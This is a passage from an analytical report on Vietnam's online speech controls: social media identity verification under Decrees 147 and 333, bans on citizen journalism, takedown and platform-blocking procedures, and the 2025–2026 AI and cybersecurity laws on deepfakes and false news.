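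The risk to anonymous speakers depends on what the police do once they know who someone is. In June 2024, half a year before the decree took effect, authorities in Phu Tho province announced that a Facebook group of supporters of the dissident lawyer Nguyen Van Dai was spreading hostile content. Altman-Lupu and Swanton report that police checked the profiles of the group's 13,328 members and identified 20 who lived in the province. Police visited them at home and demanded that they leave the group and promise not to join similar ones.

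The police did this without Decree 147, but the decree would make it much easier. A search of profiles could have missed a member who used a pen name and listed no home town, but the police would find that member by requesting phone numbers.

Project88 found that arrests for online activity rose from 48% of political arrests in 2019 to more than 80% in 2022, and that most people arrested for online speech had no known history of activism. These figures predate the decree, but they suggest that losing anonymity matters to many people besides well-known dissidents, who often write under their own names anyway.

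Altman-Lupu and Swanton's other main objection is self-censorship. They quote David Kaye, a former UN special rapporteur on free expression, who argued that even a perceived threat to anonymity encourages people to censor themselves. If he is right, the decree can silence people who think their data might be requested, even if it never is. An administrator of a Vietnamese pro-Palestine Facebook page made a similar point in *Vietnam Tightens Online Speech Controls as Cyber Law Takes Effect* (Alam, 2026), saying that this kind of law "makes people police themselves". The administrator was talking about the newer Law on Cybersecurity, and one person's impression can't show how common the effect is, which is hard to measure because posts that people decide not to write are very hard to count.

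Officials would dispute this account. The state news agency's VietnamPlus presented the new law as a milestone for the protection of human and civil rights in cyberspace. The claim has some merit, because people defrauded or defamed by strangers also have rights, and anonymity makes it harder for them to get justice. That is a reason to have a way of identifying wrongdoers, but it does not justify letting the officials who want a name decide whether they may have it.

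Verification also burdens individual users more than it burdens fraud gangs. A gang can buy SIM cards registered in other people's names as a business expense and discard them after use. The clerk has one phone and an account that her readers know. She could also buy a card in a stranger's name, but she would then be using criminals' methods to post a comment.

### The drafting papers on citizen journalism

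Fraud was only one of the reasons the ministry gave for a new decree. In papers quoted by Altman-Lupu and Swanton, the ministry calls social networks "the main front" on which propaganda spreads. It also complains of the "newspaperization" of social media, by which it means people using it to "carry out journalistic activities". In a 2020 report, the ministry said the media no longer had a monopoly on news, because ordinary citizens published reports, conducted interviews and made livestreams critical of the government.

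Two articles of the final text address this complaint. Article 35 requires social networks to stop users from posting reports, investigations and press interviews. Article 36, as Human Rights Watch describes it, prohibits account and group names that readers could mistake for those of a press agency, such as names containing "newspaper", "news" or "television". The ban on names is defensible because a page that poses as a newspaper can mislead people, but the ban on interviews is not, because it applies however accurate the interview is and whatever the page's name.

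Vietnam requires journalists to have state accreditation, so an unaccredited reporter cannot comply with the rule just by being careful. Doan Bao Chau, a journalist who had worked extensively with the *New York Times*, told Project88 that Hanoi police questioned him for nearly ten hours in June 2024. They asked about video interviews with human rights lawyers, activists and prisoners' families that he had posted on Facebook. This was before Decree 147, and the police relied on the Law on Cybersecurity. A later decree now fines people who produce journalistic-style reports, investigations or interviews on social media without authorisation, according to SGGP, a Ho Chi Minh City newspaper.

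Project88, a campaigning group, chose which passages to quote, but they come from the ministry that wrote the decree. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that verification was purely an anti-fraud measure, because the ministry wanted to stop both swindlers and people who spread criticism of the state from hiding their identities.

### What happened after the deadline

It is uncertain whether Facebook, YouTube and TikTok had verified all their Vietnamese users by March 2025. The task was large, since Vietnam has about 79 million social media accounts, according to VietnamPlus. In February 2025, five weeks before the deadline, people inside the technology companies told Project88 that they were still working out how to comply. Phạm's *Unverified accounts cannot post on Facebook* explains how to add a phone number in Facebook's settings and confirm it with a code. These instructions show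 that users could verify their accounts, but not whether Facebook blocked those who didn't.

The party's later order to crack down on anonymous accounts suggests that many remained. The decree's threat to block platforms may also have been weaker than it looks on paper, because blocking Facebook over incomplete verification would have cut off tens of millions of people, many of whom use it to run businesses.

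Nobody can yet say how verification has affected the level of fraud. Police cases rose in 2025, but platforms may have applied the rule only in part, so the rise is weak evidence of the rule's effect.

In July 2026, the list of prohibited acts moved from Article 8 of the 2018 law to Article 7 of its replacement, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Cybersecurity* (2025). On 19 August, the government that succeeded Chinh's issued Decree 333, which succeeds Decree 147 on account verification, restating its rules and adding to them. The information ministry had proposed Decree 147, but Decree 333 was proposed by the minister of public security, according to the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 333/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Cybersecurity* (2026).

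VietNamNet's account of the new decree allows a comparison with the old one:

| | Decree 147 (2024) | Decree 333 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted proof | Vietnamese phone number; identification number if the user has none | The same, or another lawful electronic identity if the user has no Vietnamese number |
| Reserved for verified accounts | Posting, commenting, livestreaming, sharing | Posting, sharing, "interactive functions" |
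| Who may ask for a user's identity | Both ministries and other competent authorities | The police ministry's cybersecurity forces |
| Time limit for the answer | None stated in Article 23 | 24 hours; 3 hours in emergencies |
| Login records | Two years, for domestic networks | At least 12 months, for domestic and foreign services |

Some of this should help against fraud. "Interactive functions" may include private messages and calls, which Decree 147 does not mention, and the 24-hour limit keeps investigators from waiting long. The three-hour limit is more worrying because it applies to emergencies that threaten national security or human life, and Human Rights Watch maintains that Vietnamese police treat any criticism of the party as a matter of national security. If police took that view of a request, they could get a critic's name within three hours, rather than the 24 allowed for a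 fraud suspect's.

Decree 333 lets officials apply cybersecurity measures only for proper purposes and after a "competent person" has approved them in writing. If this rule covers requests for a user's identity, it is a step towards the review that critics asked for. But the general clause does not require the approver to be independent of the police.

Decree 147 remained in force while the government began amending it. Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* dates the start of the consultation to 13 July 2026. The draft requires the phone number used for verification to be "already authenticated" under the law, according to VietNamNet's *Xác thực tài khoản mạng xã hội và tài khoản trò chơi*. This would prevent people from verifying accounts with unregistered SIM cards, but not with rented ones.

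A draft that Reuters reviewed in July would have barred everyone under 16 from posting, commenting or reacting on social media (The Straits Times, *Vietnam proposes banning under-16s from posting on social media*, 2026). By September the proposed ban covered only children under 13 (Yen Viet, *Vietnam's draft decree would require major social media accounts to provide contact*, 2026). Users aged 13 to 15 could take part if the platform gave their parents tools to monitor what they posted and read, whom they befriended and how long they stayed online. Both restrictions would apply to networks with at least a million visits a month from Vietnam.

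The September draft would also require anyone whose accounts, pages, channels and groups have a combined one million followers or members to send the authorities their contact details. Officials who want to know who runs a popular page must ask the platform under Decree 147, but the draft would make the owner tell them in advance, whether or not anyone had complained about a post.

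## How did the government handle deepfakes, false news and content it deemed illegal?

Decree 147 also sets one removal procedure for all content that Article 8 of the 2018 Law on Cybersecurity prohibits, so the same rules apply to a fake investment advert, a forged video and an attack on the Communist Party. It defines fake news as partly or completely false information that someone creates "for private purposes and intentions". Neither its definitions nor its rules for cross-border platforms mention AI or deepfakes.

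### From one post to a blocked platform

Suppose a Facebook page posts a video of a provincial official accepting an envelope of cash. The video may be a deepfake or it may be real. Under Article 23 of the decree, in the Government of Vietnam's text, the authorities can respond in stages:

1. A ministry or another competent authority sends Facebook a takedown request, and Facebook must remove or block the video within 24 hours. If a user in Vietnam complains that the video violates Article 8, and it does, Facebook has 48 hours.
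2. If the page posts illegal content at least five times in 30 days, or ten times in 90, the authorities can order Facebook to suspend it for 7 to 30 days.
3. After three suspensions they can order a ban. If a post infringes national security, they can do so at once.
4. If Facebook does not comply, the ministries can fine it and block its service in Vietnam until it does what they asked.

In the second step, a post counts as a violation if the information ministry or the Ministry of Public Security has asked the platform to remove it, even if no court has ruled it illegal. Fifteen such posts could therefore get a page closed in about three weeks, with a week's suspension after every five. The decree does not specify whether old posts still count after a suspension, but if they do, seven posts could be enough.

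The 48-hour rule helps deepfake victims less than it seems to, because the deadline applies only if the video violates Article 8. For complaints about a user's own rights and interests, the decree refers to consumer protection and intellectual property law, and it also lets the user sue in a Vietnamese court.

Platforms must also look for illegal content themselves and give the two ministries "tools for searching and reviewing content" on request. Article 23 does not describe these tools or state whether they should cover closed groups as well as public posts. The information ministry's broadcasting authority was to publish the results of its fact-checks on a state website, tingia.gov.vn (*tin giả* means fake news). Such a site can help against a deepfake, because officials may be able to show quickly that a meeting never took place, but it is less useful when the story is about the officials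 themselves.

On 21 May 2025 the telecoms department of the Ministry of Science and Technology told internet providers to block the messaging app Telegram and report back by 2 June, according to a document that Reuters saw. Police had reported that 68% of the 9,600 Telegram channels and groups in Vietnam broke the law, and mentioned fraud, drug trafficking and suspected links to terrorism. They also complained of large groups that spread anti-government documents. An official told Reuters that Telegram had failed to share user data in criminal investigations. Telegram said it was surprised, had answered legal requests on time, and was still processing a formal notice with a deadline of 27 May.

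Fraudsters did use Telegram, and the trade in bank accounts that the police described in 2024 ran partly through it. But by the police's own figures, about 3,000 channels and groups had done nothing illegal, and the order to block Telegram cut them off too. The police also cited anti-government documents as a reason for the block, which made it hard to present it purely as a measure against crime.

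The larger platforms have usually removed at least some of the content the government asked them to. The information ministry reported that in the first half of 2023, before Decree 147, Facebook took down about 2,500 posts, YouTube about 6,100 videos and TikTok about 400 links. Such totals do not show how many items were scams, forgeries or criticism, and the dispute over the decree is largely about that breakdown.

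### Punishing a deepfake under general law

For nearly all of Chinh's term, Vietnam had no special rules for people who made or shared deepfakes. Chu and Nguyễn, legal scholars in Hanoi and Hue, wrote in *Using Law to Manage Deepfake* (2025) that the authorities relied mainly on general criminal and administrative law, which had not kept up with the technology. They recommended a separate legal framework and drew on the examples of the European Union, the United States and China to propose clear disclosure of AI content, quick removal, responsibility for platforms and strict treatment of offenders.

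Under the general rules, someone who spread a false story without stealing anything would most likely be fined. According to The Vietnamese's *Việt Nam's Draft Decree on Fake News* (2026), the phrase "fine for seven and a half million đồng" (about US$285) had become highly familiar to the public because so many people had been penalised for posts that officials called fabricated or false. More serious cases could go to court under Article 331 of the Penal Code.

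Police Lieutenant Colonel Triệu Mạnh Tùng said in May 2026 that people increasingly used AI to spread false news and fabricated images, and that the older law did not effectively regulate or penalise this (Việt Nam News, *Using AI, deepfake technologies to create and spread fake news*, 2026). The gap was probably narrower than he suggested. A forged video of a bribe is false information whether it is made with AI or with actors, so officials could already have it removed and fine whoever posted it. But the general rules did not require AI-made content to be labelled. Labels would help viewers before an official had looked at the content.

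### The AI Law and its labels

On 10 December 2025 the National Assembly passed two laws that deal with AI-made likenesses. The AI Law came into force first, on 1 March 2026, five weeks before Chinh left office. Article 7 (National Assembly of Vietnam, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) bans using simulated people or events to "intentionally and systematically deceive or manipulate human perception and behavior", if this causes serious harm to people's rights or interests. It also bans making or spreading forgeries that could seriously damage national security or public order.

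These tests protect the state more readily than they protect a private person. A deepfake that threatens public order need only be capable of causing serious harm, but for one that injures an individual, the deception must be systematic and the harm must have happened. A single fake nude passed around a school might not meet that test, although the law's general ban on misusing AI to infringe people's rights should still cover it.

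Article 11 requires the provider, whoever offers an AI system under its own name, to make sure that the audio, images and video the system generates carry a machine-readable mark. The deployer, whoever uses the system for professional or commercial purposes, must put a clearly recognisable label on content that imitates a real person's appearance or voice or recreates a real event. Films and works of art may carry the label in a way that does not spoil them.

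Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May 2026, sets out the labelling rules for AI-generated content and also applies to foreign companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Viewers must see or hear the label before or when they reach the content. The label can be on the video, in the caption or in a spoken announcement. Edits that only improve picture quality and material that stays inside an organisation need no label, according to Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content*. Another decree has required news organisations to label potentially misleading AI content since 1 July, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam requires media to label potentially misleading AI-generated content from July* (2026).

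The labelling rules have several weaknesses as a defence against malicious deepfakes. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-commercial use, so someone who forges a video of a neighbour out of spite may have no duty to label it. People who want to deceive will not label their work anyway. The machine-readable mark could help platforms catch some forgeries, but only if the forger used a tool that adds the mark and did not remove it. AI systems already running on 1 March 2026 have until 1 March 2027 to comply, or until 1 September 2027 in health care, education and finance. The law sets no fines and leaves them to the government.

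The AI Law also exempts AI used only for defence, security or cryptographic purposes. It would not apply to such a system if the police built one to search social media for illegal posts.

### The new Cybersecurity Law and its fines

The second law replaced the 2018 Law on Cybersecurity. Legislators proposed an explicit ban on AI impersonation on 31 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the National Assembly passed the law six weeks later. It took effect on 1 July 2026. In the Assembly's text, Article 7 prohibits using AI or new technologies to "illegally impersonate another person's video, images, or voice". The article does not explain when an imitation is legal, so a comedian who clones a politician's voice can't tell from it whether that is allowed.

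The same provision prohibits creating or spreading anything on the law's list of banned content, which includes propaganda against the state and insults to leaders. Article 13 is more useful for protecting individuals because it treats forged images or voices that damage someone's reputation, honour or dignity as illegal content, whatever technology the forger used. Article 14 obliges platforms to remove such content.

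Platforms still have 24 hours to act on a police request, as under Decree 147, but now have only six hours in emergencies that threaten national security. Kian Vesteinsson, a co-author of internet freedom reports by the US group Freedom House, told Alam that six hours is too short for a platform's staff to work out whether a post breaks local law, and that the limit encourages them to remove too much. He pointed to the risk of excessive fines or a complete block.

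The risk of being blocked, rather than fined, is a good reason to expect companies to remove too much content. The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 330/2026/ND-CP sanctioning administrative violations in cybersecurity and personal data protection* (2026), which the new government issued on 19 August, sets a fine of 100 to 140 million dong (about US$3,800 to US$5,300) for missing a removal deadline. That is trivial for Facebook, but for the same violation the authorities can make a company stop providing its service in Vietnam or have its app deleted from the Vietnamese app stores. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Issues Cybersecurity and Personal Data Protection Sanctions Decree* (2026) describes much larger fines of up to 5% of annual revenue, but these are for sending personal data abroad illegally.

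Decree 330 singles out one use of deepfakes. Anyone who forges a face or voice with AI to get through an account check can be fined 30 to 50 million dong (about US$1,140 to US$1,900). This supports the banks' face checks. False information that affects security and order carries a fine of 10 to 20 million dong, whether it is a deepfake or a typed rumour. That is a modest result, given that Tùng announced in May that the draft would strictly penalise AI-made images and videos.

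Decree 174, which also sets fines, had come into force seven weeks earlier. Its fines for false posts that seriously damage reputations are 20 to 30 million dong, according to SGGP's *Disseminating fake news could incur fines up to VND50 Million (US$1,900)*. Where Decrees 174 and 330 cover the same act, Decree 330 applies if the violation concerns cybersecurity.

Chinh's government was in office for only part of this:

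| Measure | In force | Under Chinh? | Bearing on deepfakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decree 147 | 25 December 2024 | Yes | General removal rules |
| AI Law | 1 March 2026 | Yes | Bans harmful deception; requires labels |
| Decree 142 | 1 May 2026 | No | Details of labelling |
| New Cybersecurity Law | 1 July 2026 | Passed, but not in force | Bans AI impersonation; six-hour removals |
| Decree 328 | Issued 19 August 2026 | In draft | Procedure for judging false news |
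| Decree 330 | 19 August 2026 | No | Fines |

For most of his term, Chinh's government could have deepfakes removed but had no rule specifically about them. The special fines and the procedure for judging false news came in under his successor, although The Vietnamese was already reporting on a draft fake-news decree in February 2026.

### Who decides what is false

The main criticism of these powers is that the government can use them as easily against a true video as against a forged one. The government defends them as necessary. *Vietnam strengthens protection of human, civil rights in cyberspace*, from the state news agency's VietnamPlus, presents the ban on deepfakes as part of a legal framework that combines technological progress with human protection. There is also a reasonable case for acting quickly, since a forged video can do most of its damage in a day. Chu and Nguyễn found quick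 removal and platform responsibility among the leading principles abroad.

The bigger problem is what officials may remove and who decides. Some of the banned categories do not require a post to be false. Article 13 of the new Cybersecurity Law bans propaganda that causes "direct or indirect harm" to the state's interests or its international reputation, and an accurate report on a corrupt minister could cause such harm. The article also bans calls to boycott a company's products if they damage its business, even if the complaint is true.

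The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 328/2026/ND-CP prevention and combat of fake news and false information* (2026) defines false news as information that is "untrue or only partly true" and that harms security, reputation or other protected interests. Decree 147 also covered partly false information, but its definition required a private purpose. Decree 328 drops that requirement, so an honest mistake can qualify. The most serious class includes false news that harms the reputation of the party, the state or their senior leaders. False news about an ordinary person usually falls into the lower class, which officials check later.

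Ministries and local governments, down to the lowest level, check content in their own fields. If the video of the envelope is about an official in the provincial government, that government may be the one to decide whether it is genuine. It can find the video authentic, false or impossible to verify. If it finds the video false, it must label it within 24 hours, and platforms must remove it and act on similar material. The government can also notify the poster's employer and neighbours. Officials can withdraw a label applied by mistake, and the Ministry of Public Security inspects the other agencies' work. Both safeguards are run by the state, and the law places cybersecurity under the party's leadership.

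Posting the video is risky even if it is genuine. Decree 330 allows fines for "untruthful or unverified information" that affects the rights of organisations or individuals, so the poster might be fined for publishing the video before anyone had confirmed it. If it came from a surveillance camera, the decree's ban on disclosing recorded data could also apply. The only exception is for a written request from a competent authority, with none for journalism or the public interest, according to The Vietnamese's *25 Million Đồng Fine and Permanent Deletion for Posting Surveillance Footage* (2026). People caught on camera have a claim to privacy, but an official who takes a bribe should not benefit from it. A forger would not face the fine for disclosing recorded data, because a forger has recorded nobody.

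The Vietnamese's *Commune Police Granted Power to Fine Up to 100 Million Đồng* (2026) reported that commune police, the lowest level of the force, can fine people up to 100 million dong (about US$3,800) for online "distortion". The officers who decide on these fines may know both the critic and the official they criticised.

Past prosecutions give good reason to worry about such discretion. Human Rights Watch counted at least 36 critics sentenced in 2024. Courts sentenced them under the Penal Code, so the count does not measure how officials use takedown requests or fines for false news. But it shows that Vietnamese authorities treat sincere criticism as an offence when a law is worded loosely enough to let them, and these decrees are worded at least as loosely.

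Decree 328 creates a category of false news that contains information "to which citizens may not have access". Officials do not label such items or warn the public about them, but can have them removed without public notice. This rule is hard to explain as protection from falsehood. A wholly invented story is unlikely to contain restricted information, so the rule seems to fit a leaked document with an error in it better than a deepfake.
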